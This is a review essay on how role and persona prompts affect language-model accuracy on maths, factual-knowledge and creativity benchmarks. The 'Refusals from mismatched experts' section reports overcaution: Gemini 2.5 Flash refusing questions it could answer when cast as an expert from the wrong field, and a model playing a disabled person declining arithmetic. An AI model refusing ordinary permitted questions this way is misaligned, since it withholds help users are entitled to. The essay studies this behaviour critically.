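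The other obvious control is a plain instruction with no role. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) tested one on AQuA with a later version of GPT-3.5 in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*. "You are a" followed by a suitable profession scored 65.75 percent, while an instruction to solve the maths question correctly scored 65.35 percent, a difference of one question. Using both together scored 62.99 percent.

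### Optimised role prompts

Kong and colleagues never combined a role with the step-by-step sentence, which would have tested their explanation most directly. If a role works only by triggering written reasoning, it should add little when the sentence already triggers it. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) did combine the two in *ORPP*, but to test whether their method could improve other people's prompts.

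ORPP writes the role automatically. For each of ten practice questions, the model proposes three roles and answers the question in each. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, scores the answers. The model then reads the best and worst prompts, analyses why they differ and writes three new ones, for ten rounds. Three of the most successful pairs of question and role serve as examples from which the model writes a new role for every test question. Duan and colleagues tried this on two Qwen2.5 models and six benchmarks of maths, science and medicine, some of which also test knowledge. These are the average scores:

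| Prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Step by step | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| ORPP role | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| ORPP role and step by step | 65.0 | 67.8 |

If the role and the sentence worked independently, their combined gain should be roughly 3.5 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger. It was 2.5 and 1.7, which suggests that they partly do the same thing. The overlap is weaker but still present without GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which scores fluctuated. More strikingly, the effect of roles has shrunk since 2023. An elaborate search for good roles gained about two points, less than a bare job title had gained on AQuA two years earlier.

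How far ORPP's prompts are role prompts is also debatable. In one worked example, the opening sentence about an expert in cellular biology stays the same in every round, while the search adds instructions to explain the mechanism in detail, say why other explanations are wrong, and include examples. Duan and colleagues included no simple role for comparison, so their results don't show how much the search improved on "You are a biologist".

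Duan and colleagues did compare ORPP with two methods that optimise prompts without requiring a role, OPRO and SPO. These gained between 0.6 and 1.2 points on average, while ORPP gained 2.1 and 2.4. This is the paper's best evidence that roles themselves help, but OPRO and SPO produce one prompt for a whole benchmark, while ORPP writes one for each question, and a prompt tailored to the question can include hints. For a chemistry problem, ORPP's role was an organic chemist experienced with Grignard reagents and oxidations, both of which the problem involves. In this role, the model correctly answered that the product has 11 carbon atoms, but only by counting five carbons in the nine-carbon starting material and later adding four from unspecified "added groups". Duan and colleagues present this as a success, and a benchmark that marks only final answers would count it as correct.

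### Questions a role fixes and questions it breaks

Kim and colleagues showed that an average gain of two points from assigning a role usually reflects both corrected answers and new errors. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same 12 benchmarks as Kong and colleagues, and had a model choose a suitable profession for each question. In one comparison on AQuA, the role corrected 40 wrong answers and spoiled 35 right ones. If roles helped and hurt equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. On Coin Flip, a role corrected 20 answers and spoiled 90.

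A badly chosen role causes some of the errors. Kim and colleagues describe a maths problem set on a building project, for which the model chose the role of civil engineer and then got the answer wrong. But some of the 35 answers that became wrong when a role was added may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Two runs without a role would also disagree on some questions, and the comparison doesn't include a second such run to show how many.

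For Llama 3, the role lowered accuracy on 7 of the 12 benchmarks. On Last Letter, GPT-4 went from 19.8 percent with no role to 92.8 percent with one, while the much smaller Llama 3 scored 86.4 percent with no role and 86.1 percent with one. Llama 3 is very unlikely to be the better reasoner. It probably spelled out the letters even without a role, while GPT-4 did not, so adding the role didn't change how Llama 3 approached the task.

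Later work has confirmed that the effect is uneven. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower scores by almost 30 points. *PHAnToM* (2025) found that personas also change how models reason about what other people know and believe, sometimes for the worse.

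### Combining answers with and without a role

Assigning a role can correct a model's answers to some questions and introduce errors in others. Kim and colleagues designed a method called Jekyll & Hyde to keep the gains and avoid the losses. The model answers each question once with a role and once without, then evaluates both answers and picks the better one. LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the model compares the pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, it repeats the comparison, up to five times, before stopping.

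With GPT-4, Jekyll & Hyde raised average accuracy over the 12 benchmarks by 9.98 points. Kim and colleagues repeat this figure in the abstract of the published version, *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025). Last Letter alone accounts for 6.1 of those points, and the average gain over the other 11 benchmarks is 4.2. Assigning the role without choosing between answers raised the average over all 12 by 8.5 points, so the choice added only 1.5.

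The method also uses about four model calls per question, and extra calls help even without a role. They are usually used for majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. Kong and colleagues tested this with ten answers per question. Voting without a role raised accuracy on AQuA from 53.5 to 61.0 percent, most of the gain the role had produced. Voting also reduced the role's lead over the step-by-step sentence on Last Letter from 31.0 points to 3.4.

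Kim and colleagues compared their method with voting on two benchmarks, using a similar number of calls.

| Model and benchmark | No-role voting | Role voting | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AQuA | 70.9 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4, Shuffled Objects | 46.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5, AQuA | 66.1 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3.5, Shuffled Objects | 34.0 | 33.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3, AQuA | 60.6 | 59.1 | 54.1 |
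| Llama 3, Shuffled Objects | 49.9 | 47.1 | 48.6 |

The combination scored higher than no-role voting with both GPT models and lower with Llama 3. Even the higher scores don't show that the role was necessary, because the evaluator is told to solve the question step by step before comparing the answers. This adds another attempt at the problem, this time with explicit reasoning. To isolate the role's contribution, Kim and colleagues would have had to give the same evaluator two answers written without a role.

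They came closer to this in their next method, which makes the choice while the answer is still being written. In Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Persona Switch*, the model writes the next paragraph of its reasoning twice, once with the role in the prompt and once without. The program keeps the version in which the model was more confident, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. Confidence here is the average gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at each position,

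$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(p_j^{(1)} - p_j^{(2)}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the paragraph. If the model gives its first choice 90 percent and its second 5, that token contributes 0.85. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on five of the benchmarks, with role prompts taken from Kong and colleagues. The average scores were as follows:

| Method | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
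|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 41.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 |
| Role | 35.9 | 57.6 | 67.6 |
| Random choice at each step | 40.6 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| Persona Switch | 44.1 | 65.6 | 74.5 |

The role by itself now lowered the average for every model. This may be partly due to the prompts. One appendix lists the role for both maths benchmarks as a teacher of last-letter puzzles, but another lists a maths teacher for AQuA, so it is unclear which role the models received. Even so, switching between prompts helped, and for the two Llama models, even choosing a prompt at random at each step worked better than using either prompt alone.

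Kim and colleagues then replaced the role-play answer with a second no-role answer, generated with some randomness in word choice. With Llama 3.2 on AQuA, this scored 44.5 percent, compared with 44.9 percent with the role and 40.9 percent for the plain no-role prompt. The role therefore added one correct answer out of 254. On Last Letter, the scores were 69.8, 72.8 and 65.4 percent, so the role added 15 correct answers out of 500. Two other kinds of randomness did worse, and Kim and colleagues conclude that roles produce usefully different lines of reasoning. That may be true on Last Letter. But the best no-role version still achieved 90 percent of the gain on AQuA and 60 percent on Last Letter, and that part of the gain comes from choosing between answers.

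### Models trained to reason

Developers now train models to write out their reasoning by default, often by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of responses that led to correct answers more likely. If roles helped mainly by triggering written reasoning, they should help such a model less.

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 personas on a range of open models using MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It divided each model's accuracy with its worst persona by its accuracy with its best, so a score of 1 would mean the persona made no difference. Qwen3-32B, which was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scored 0.97, while Llama 3.1 8B, which was not, scored 0.71. Size also matters, as Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.93 without RLVR. The only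 notable persona effect in that model was the harm from a "dumb" persona, which got 67.5 percent of the problems right, compared with 72.6 percent for a carpenter and 71.8 percent for a maths expert.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the gap to shrink. If personas appear in the prompts during training, the ideal result multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every persona:

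$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy with a given persona before training, *a′* is the accuracy after training, and β again sets how closely the trained model must match the original. With a factor of 20, personas that scored 40 and 60 percent before training would score 93 and 97 percent afterwards.

A controlled experiment only partly supported the theory. Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic problems and tested them on MATH500. Ordinary training, without personas, raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.68, while training with a random persona in each prompt raised it to 0.82. The stability of Qwen3-32B is therefore probably due in part to its general ability, and MATH500 may be too easy for it. On 30 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy ranged from 19 to 29 percent depending on the persona,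 although that gap amounts to only about three problems.

None of these experiments used a current frontier model, but the trend among the models tested is towards smaller benefits from a role. Part of the reason may be that reasoning models play their roles less fully. Oh and colleagues had an LLM judge compare solutions written in the persona of a kindergartener. The judge rated Llama 3.1 8B more childlike in 50 percent of pairs and Qwen3-32B more childlike in 33 percent. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) also concludes that models optimised for reasoning are poorly suited to role play, and that asking a model to reason step by step can make it worse at staying in character.

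## Benchmark experiments on factual knowledge

Writing out its working can help a model catch mistakes on a maths problem, but it helps less with a question such as which nerve serves a particular muscle, because the model must have learned the fact. A role adds no facts, so "You are an expert" should raise accuracy on such questions only where the model has learned the answer but tends not to give it. Most tests of this prediction use MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, or harder sets in the same style. These sets don't test recall alone, since a physics question may also need a calculation, but they depend far more on knowledge than a task such as joining the last letters of names does.

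### Early results

Salewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model playing a bird expert described birds better than one playing a car expert. They also found that a model playing a man described cars better than one playing a woman, so the roles brought out stereotypes as well as expertise. *Principled Personas* lists this work among studies that lacked a no-role baseline. Without one, the difference between the bird and car experts could mean that the bird role improved the descriptions or that the car role made them worse.

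Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared 162 roles with a baseline of no role, using 2,410 MMLU questions and open models from four families. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. No role did significantly better than the baseline, and some did worse. With Qwen2.5, at both 7 and 72 billion parameters, none of the roles made a significant difference. Using a role that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, helped by only 0.4 percentage points over a role from another field.

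Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if someone could pick the best role for each question. That sounds like a reason to search for the right role, but a long list of roles would produce the same result by luck. If a model guessed independently among four options under each role, the chance that at least one of just ten roles gave the right answer would be

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

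Assigning a role is useful in practice only if someone can choose the right role before seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to choose roles and also tried several simpler rules. Most of these methods were only marginally better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen2.5 they were worse.

Changing the role also changes the prompt's wording, which can itself affect scores. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) measured this effect using 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" and compared it with the effect of a different set of 162 personas, which covered religions, political views and social classes as well as jobs. Accuracy varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, so the content of a persona does matter.

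Expertise mattered only in narrow subjects, though. When Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked the prompts by accuracy across all of MMLU, the prompt with no persona came first. The psychologist persona came first on psychology questions, 20th on the social sciences as a whole and 56th overall. On health questions, the prompt with no persona beat every medical persona, including the doctor, the surgeon and the nurse.

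### The Wharton study

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, is the most thorough test of repeated answers. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field score 65 percent on it, and skilled outsiders with web access score 34 percent. The second was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

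Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. Repetition matters because models answer questions this hard inconsistently. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may get it right only a few times.

The expert prompts told the model that it was a world-class expert with deep knowledge of a named field, such as physics or law. Three other prompts implied ignorance:

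- "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject."
- A young child who "sometimes mixes things up".
- A toddler, aged four, who believes that the moon is cheese.

For the baseline, Basil and colleagues kept the standard system prompt for GPQA, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," which itself assigns something of a role. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a field of expertise when the model has already been told it is intelligent.

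Assigning an expert persona produced no reliable gain on GPQA Diamond in any of the six models. On MMLU-Pro, in five of the models, no expert persona significantly raised the score, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher with all five expert personas and gained 8.9 points with the engineering expert (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Since experts in different fields all helped on the same mixture of engineering, law and chemistry questions, the gain probably came from something the prompts shared, such as the praise or the extra length, and not from knowledge of a field. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same family, showed no such gain.

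Basil and colleagues then sorted the experts by how closely their field matched each question. For a physics question, they compared a physics expert with a mathematician, from an adjacent field, and an economist, from an unrelated one. On GPQA Diamond, none of the three kinds of expert did significantly better than the baseline, so a poor choice of expert cannot explain the lack of gains.

The low-knowledge personas had a larger effect. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and the layperson lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the toddler role harmed the performance of four out of six models. According to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the toddler consistently reduced performance, while the layperson's effect varied by model.

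In one exception, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, more than any expert persona did. Basil and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the model. With dozens of comparisons, a few should pass a significance test by chance, although this one passed comfortably (p = 0.005).

### Refusals from mismatched experts

Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer when given an expert role from the wrong field, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. It refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, or 42 percent. If refusals count as wrong answers, the highest score it could get at that rate is 58 percent. The model would attempt these questions without the role, so the lower score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

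This fits Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play, in which the model improvises a character. An economist asked about organic chemistry would plausibly decline to answer, so a model playing one declines too. Refusing may be the right behaviour for a customer-service assistant built around a narrow expert, but it only makes the model less useful to someone who added the expert to get better answers.

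Refusals do not always follow logically from the persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that refusal rates could differ greatly between personas with the same meaning, and between demographic groups. They cite earlier work in which a model playing a physically disabled person responded that it could not do mathematical calculations. Physical disability has no bearing on arithmetic, so the refusal came from a stereotype.

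### Recall and style

Benchmark results mostly do not support many users' impression that expert roles improve answers. To reconcile the two, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that a persona's effect depends on the stage of training at which the model learned the skill a task needs.

On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6 percent with no persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest expert persona and 66.3 percent with the longest. MT-Bench consists of open-ended requests in eight categories, and an LLM judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. On this benchmark, long expert personas raised scores in writing, role play, reasoning (by 0.40), information extraction (by 0.65), and science and technology (by 0.60). Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in maths.

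In Hu and colleagues' explanation, a model learns facts in pre-training, while instruction tuning, a part of post-training, teaches it to follow directions about format and tone and to refuse harmful requests. A persona is a direction about how to write, so it strengthens the habits from instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that it also pushes the model into an instruction-following mode, which makes it worse at recalling facts.

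In one of their examples, a model was asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, it wrote a vague note that scored 7. With a writing persona, it added a subject line and listed three points for the supervisor to comment on. This version scored 9, though the changes required no new knowledge. In the other example, the model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a maths persona, it counted nine combinations that total less than 3, when there is only one.

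Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more and brought larger gains on tasks that depend on instruction tuning, which supports the account. A long "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 percent, about twice the gain from the shortest version. Models with more training in following system prompts also had larger drops on MMLU. But these results don't show that a separate instruction-following mode exists, since a long passage on an unrelated subject, such as the weather, might interfere with recall just as much.

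The sorting of tasks is less convincing. Hu and colleagues class logical reasoning as a skill from pre-training, which accounts for the fall in maths, but they credit the rise in the reasoning category to better formatting. With that much freedom, the account could fit almost any pattern of gains and losses. Their results for individual models are also less tidy than the summary:

| Model | MMLU, default prompt | MMLU, expert | Writing, default prompt | Writing, expert |
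|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 8.05 | 7.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 7.35 | 7.20 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 7.95 | 7.70 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 7.60 | 6.25 |

Expert personas lowered MMLU scores in all five models but improved writing only in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.1 of a point, which is well within the margin of error. The headline MT-Bench figures seem to come largely from that model, since its changes in reasoning, coding and science match them exactly. With Mistral-7B, expert personas lowered the average over all eight categories from 8.74 to 7.16. So the paper gives fairly good evidence that expert personas lower MMLU scores in small models, and weak evidence that they improve writing.

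Even some of the MMLU losses may not be failures of recall. On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3 percent to 21.8 percent with expert personas, below the roughly 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. A model that had only lost access to the facts should not score below chance, so a more likely cause is that many of its replies did not contain an answer in the required form.

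PRISM, the system that Hu and colleagues built from these findings, is designed to avoid using personas on factual questions. It trains a small add-on to reproduce the answers that a persona improved, and a switch that turns the add-on on or off for each request. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch left the add-on off for about 94 percent of MMLU questions. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7 percent, while the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

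*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that expert roles change the style of an answer. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and a model from a different company scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. With the most carefully chosen roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01.

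The answers in expert roles were longer and had more caveats and technical terms. Xiao and colleagues found that this helped when someone wanted advice, for instance about chest pain when climbing stairs, but hurt when someone wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation. These differences would also explain why a user might think the expert was more accurate. However, the judge assessed accuracy without an answer key, so its score is weaker evidence than a benchmark result.

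### Should an expert role at least do no harm?

*Principled Personas* asks what a role ought to do before measuring what it does. A good model should give its best answer without being told to be an expert, so an expert role need not bring any gain. But it should never make the model worse. If *M*(*p*, *T*) is the model's score on task *T* with persona *p*, and ∅ stands for no persona, the requirement is

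$$M(p_{\text{expert}}, T) - M(\varnothing, T) \ge 0$$

Allowing for statistical noise, the nine models did at least as well with an expert persona as with none on 78 to 100 percent of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with no significant losses on any task when the experts were chosen to suit each question. The worst result was Gemma 2 27B's with very narrow specialists, which brought significant losses on 22 percent of tasks and gains on 11 percent.

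This result is less negative about expert roles than Hu and colleagues', perhaps because the prompts differed. *Principled Personas* described each expert in one short sentence, such as "You are an expert in biology", and some of its models were about ten times as large. Short personas also lowered scores less than longer ones in Hu and colleagues' experiment, though still by 3.6 points.

The significant average gains in *Principled Personas* came from roles that another model wrote after reading the question. For a history question, that model might propose an expert in Minoan civilisation. Such a role gives the model answering the question a hint about its topic. Fixed experts, such as one biology expert for every biology question, brought no significant gain on average. Moving from an unrelated expert to a related one, or from a related one to an exact match, added just 0.2 points.

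The second requirement is that details irrelevant to a task, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. The models did badly on this, as such details had significant effects on between 14 and 59 percent of tasks. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and the worst of several noisy results tends to look bad by chance. But these details also lowered accuracy on average. Telling the models to ignore them helped only the largest ones, so adding biographical details to make an expert more vivid carries some risk of lowering accuracy.

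*Scientific Agents* (2026) tested detailed professional profiles on nine science benchmarks and compared them with more alternatives than most earlier work had. The table shows how the profile matched to the subject performed against each alternative.

| Compared with | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| No profile | −0.6 |
| A one-sentence persona | −0.5 |
| General advice on being rigorous | −0.9 |
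| A profile from an unrelated field | −0.3 |

The confidence interval for the comparison with no profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, which almost rules out a useful average gain. The profile also did no better than general advice without a persona, or than a profile from the wrong profession. If detailed expertise helped a model recall facts, the profile should at least have done better than one from the wrong profession.

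*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), published the same month, reports the opposite, with gains of 12 to 44 percent across 20 models and seven benchmarks. But its method combines a role with an instruction to reason step by step, so the gains can't be credited to the role alone.

### Different models, opposite effects

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge that is scarce in most training data. Native speakers checked 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, on topics such as proverbs, burial customs and the meaning of a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Eight models answered them in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two. The ten personas were social roles, such as a professor, a married woman or a teenage boy, each from one of two Igbo states.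 None was specifically an expert on Igbo culture.

On multiple-choice questions, every persona raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 10.4 points on average, but lowered that of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages, by roughly five to six points from 93.2 percent. GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points, and no persona significantly changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The effect depended on the model, so a study of only one of them could have concluded that personas help, harm or make no difference.

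The choice of persona mattered much less than the choice of model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the professor persona raised accuracy by 12.8 points and the widowed woman persona by 8.1. The choice of state changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in any model. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the persona cued Llama to answer more carefully rather than supplying cultural knowledge. That is plausible, but a sentence with no persona in it might have worked as well.

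Choosing the right option in this test is also weak evidence of knowledge. When Uzor and colleagues asked for written explanations without a persona, GPT-4o mini gave a fully correct one only 2.3 percent of the time, although it had chosen the right option on 87.0 percent of the same questions. They did not collect explanations with personas, so Llama may have improved only at picking plausible options.

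### Why implied ignorance has the stronger effect

An expert role can add little to what a model does by default. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) points out that developers train models to perform well, so a competent persona matches their usual behaviour, while an incompetent one requires them to depart from it. Lu and colleagues' map of roles fits this, since it places the default character close to consultants and reviewers.

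A role can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it knows, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, a model knows the answers to 70, gets 95 percent of those right, and guesses on the other 30. It averages 74 correct answers. An expert role that removed every slip would raise the average to 77.5 at most, because the model would still have to guess on the other 30. An ignorant role that spoiled a fifth of the model's right answers among the 70 would lower the average to 60.7.

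Some of the Wharton prompts come close to giving that instruction. They describe a young child who mixes things up and a toddler who holds a false belief about the moon, while the layperson only lacks training. This may explain why the toddler role lowered accuracy more consistently than the layperson role.

Encouraging a model to doubt its reasoning may be enough to lower its accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a prompt that encouraged uncertainty throughout its reasoning, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, it fell from 58.4 to 46.3 percent. A prompt to match confidence to the strength of the reasoning, and to identify which field's methods apply, raised accuracy on the same questions to 62.0 percent. A persona that implies ignorance could lower accuracy in the same way as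 the uncertainty prompt, by making the model abandon answers it would otherwise have given.

Even so, models given these personas answer far more accurately than the people they imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had six models take a Norwegian reading test as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11. The prompt warned that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 69 percent, while the models scored between 96 and 99 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the more capable of the two Gemini models, matched the pupils less closely than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls this problem a failure to "unknow" things, and *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it competence leakage.

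Question difficulty may explain why a toddler role hurt several models' performance in the Wharton study while a schoolchild role barely affected performance on Balog and Bakken's reading test. The reading test's questions were easy for the models, and the prompt included the passage containing the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a model may answer a question correctly in only some of its 25 attempts, so a role that makes it slightly more prone to doubt or error is more likely to change the result.

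## Creativity tests that compare a role with a plain instruction

A role that lowers exam scores might still make ideas more original, but experimenters can attribute that gain to the role only if they compare it with a plain instruction to be original. Few experiments include both, and most of those combine the role or the instruction with something else.

### Six roles and four kinds of prompt

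Zhao and colleagues tested both a role and a plain instruction on their 700 Torrance-style questions, in separate tests. In the first, they used a system prompt to have the model answer as an engineer, a farmer, a merchant, a scientist, an artist or a primary school pupil, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The scientist scored highest of the six on all four criteria. With the other five roles, the model scored lower on fluency and flexibility than it did without a role, but higher on originality.

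Zhao and colleagues link the scientist's lead to the knowledge and education that people associate with scientists. But that can't explain why the farmer and schoolchild roles also increased originality. Perhaps almost any role moves the model away from its usual answers. The scientist's lead is also the opposite of what Liam Hudson found, although his schoolchildren played "diligent" scientists and "eccentric" artists.

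The second test compared four prompts without roles. One gave only the task, and another added a description of what makes an answer creative. A third gave the task first and the description afterwards, so that the model revised its first answer. The fourth included an instruction to reason step by step. The description raised originality and flexibility, and raised overall creativity on six of the seven tasks.

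The exception was the unusual uses task, which is nearly the same as the AUT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this task was already clear enough. It asks for unusual and diverse uses, so even the basic prompt contained much of the instruction. Some models also had little room to improve. GPT-3.5, for example, again averaged 5 out of 5 for fluency.

Revising a first answer raised originality but lowered fluency and flexibility, as did five of the six roles. Zhao and colleagues think a request to revise implies that the first answer was poor, so the model drops ideas it could have kept. They did not test whether roles or instructions raised originality more.

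Zhao and colleagues' evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people is also weaker than the correlation of 0.56 suggests. Twenty people compared 84 pairs of answers and chose the more creative one in each, or called a tie. Zhao and colleagues converted these choices into scores by giving the winner the higher of GPT-4's own two scores and the loser the lower, then correlated the results with GPT-4's scores. Someone who disagreed with GPT-4 about a pair only swapped two of GPT-4's scores, so the correlation would probably have been positive even if people had chosen at random.

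### The Pulitzer-winning author

Morain and Ventura (2025), in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, used human raters as well as a model. They collected jokes, poems, six-word stories and very short fiction written under four kinds of prompt:

- The basic prompt asked for, say, a joke that was "completely new and original", and set a length limit.
- The hand-written prompt began "You are a Pulitzer-winning author" and went on to describe themes and the emotional effect on the reader.
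- The optimised prompt came from OPRO, the automatic method that Duan and colleagues also used as a comparison for their roles. It ran for 100 rounds, and GPT-4o scored the results.
- The reasoning condition gave the basic prompt to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o wrote everything else.

The more complex methods, including OPRO and R1, did not produce significantly better, more novel or more creative work than the basic prompt. This is a reason to be wary of elaborate prompts, but the design could not isolate the effect of a role. The Pulitzer prompt adds a role, a theme and a target emotion together, while the basic prompt already includes a request for originality. Morain and Ventura also kept only 10 of 100 pieces for each combination of prompt type and form of writing, using GPT-4o's scores as a guide. Picking the best of a large batch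 tends to hide differences between prompts, and ten pieces are too few to detect a small difference.

OPRO's prompt for short fiction also shows how scoring stories one at a time can miss how similar they are. The prompt has the model imagine a world where rain holds people's memories and write from the perspective of a raindrop. A reader might find any one of these stories novel, even though all the stories written from this prompt would be about a raindrop.

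GPT-4o consistently gave higher ratings than people did, even though its prompt for scoring jokes assigned it the role of an expert in humour and a critical judge "who is difficult to please but still fair".

### Personas and instructions on the Alternative Uses Task

The most detailed comparison is *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study from Purdue University and J.P. Morgan AI Research. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, listed uses for seven objects: a book, a fork, a paperclip, a wallet, a plate, a bar of soap and a tin can. Each use had to be five words long with no adjectives, so that richer prose could not raise a persona's score.

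For each object, Moon and colleagues collected 25 uses per condition. Without a persona, the model answered the same prompt five times, and they kept the first five uses from each answer. With personas, the model answered once as each of five people, each described in a biography of several hundred words. One biography describes Yuki Tanaka, a manufacturing manager in Detroit who gets up at 5:45 and takes salsa lessons.

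Several of the prompts come from Goes, Volpe and colleagues (2023), who tried to get more creative answers from GPT-4 by sending it a series of forceful messages in *Pushing GPT's Creativity to Its Limits*. Moon and colleagues' most effective prompt adapts this method. The model writes a list of uses, receives the message "Really? Is this the best you can do?" and writes another list. Three more rounds follow, the last after the warning "This is your last chance," and only the fifth list counts. The prompt also defines creativity and gives hints, such as looking for things made of the same material as the object.

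This prompt is therefore not a plain instruction. A better candidate is the prompt that Moon and colleagues label "Expert", which assigns no role despite its name. It contains the same definition and hints, without the five rounds. In the table, "creativity description" refers to the "Expert" prompt and "five-round prompt" to the longer version.

| Prompt | Originality (distance) | Originality (judge) | Creativity (judge) | Utility (judge) |
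|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10.79 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Creativity description | 11.25 | 2.28 | 2.71 | 4.39 |
| Step-back reasoning | 12.86 | 2.74 | 2.95 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 11.89 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas | 13.61 | 2.97 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Five-round prompt | 17.15 | 3.17 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
| Five-round prompt with evolved personas | 17.65 | 3.31 | 3.39 | 3.38 |

The first column gives the average distance between the embeddings of each use and the nearest common use. The common uses come from lists that the same model wrote when asked for them. The other columns give scores from 1 to 5 from another open model, Qwen3.6-27B. To score creativity, it ranked batches that mixed uses from all the conditions, without being shown which prompt had produced each use.

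Five randomly chosen personas raised judged creativity from 2.72 to 2.96 with almost no loss of utility. The difference is well outside the margins of error, which were 0.09 for the task-only prompt and 0.04 for the personas. Those margins cover only repeated runs with the same five personas, but a lucky choice of personas probably doesn't explain the gain, because four other sets of five, chosen in different ways, scored between 2.91 and 2.99. The set of the most typical personas in the pool scored 2.99.

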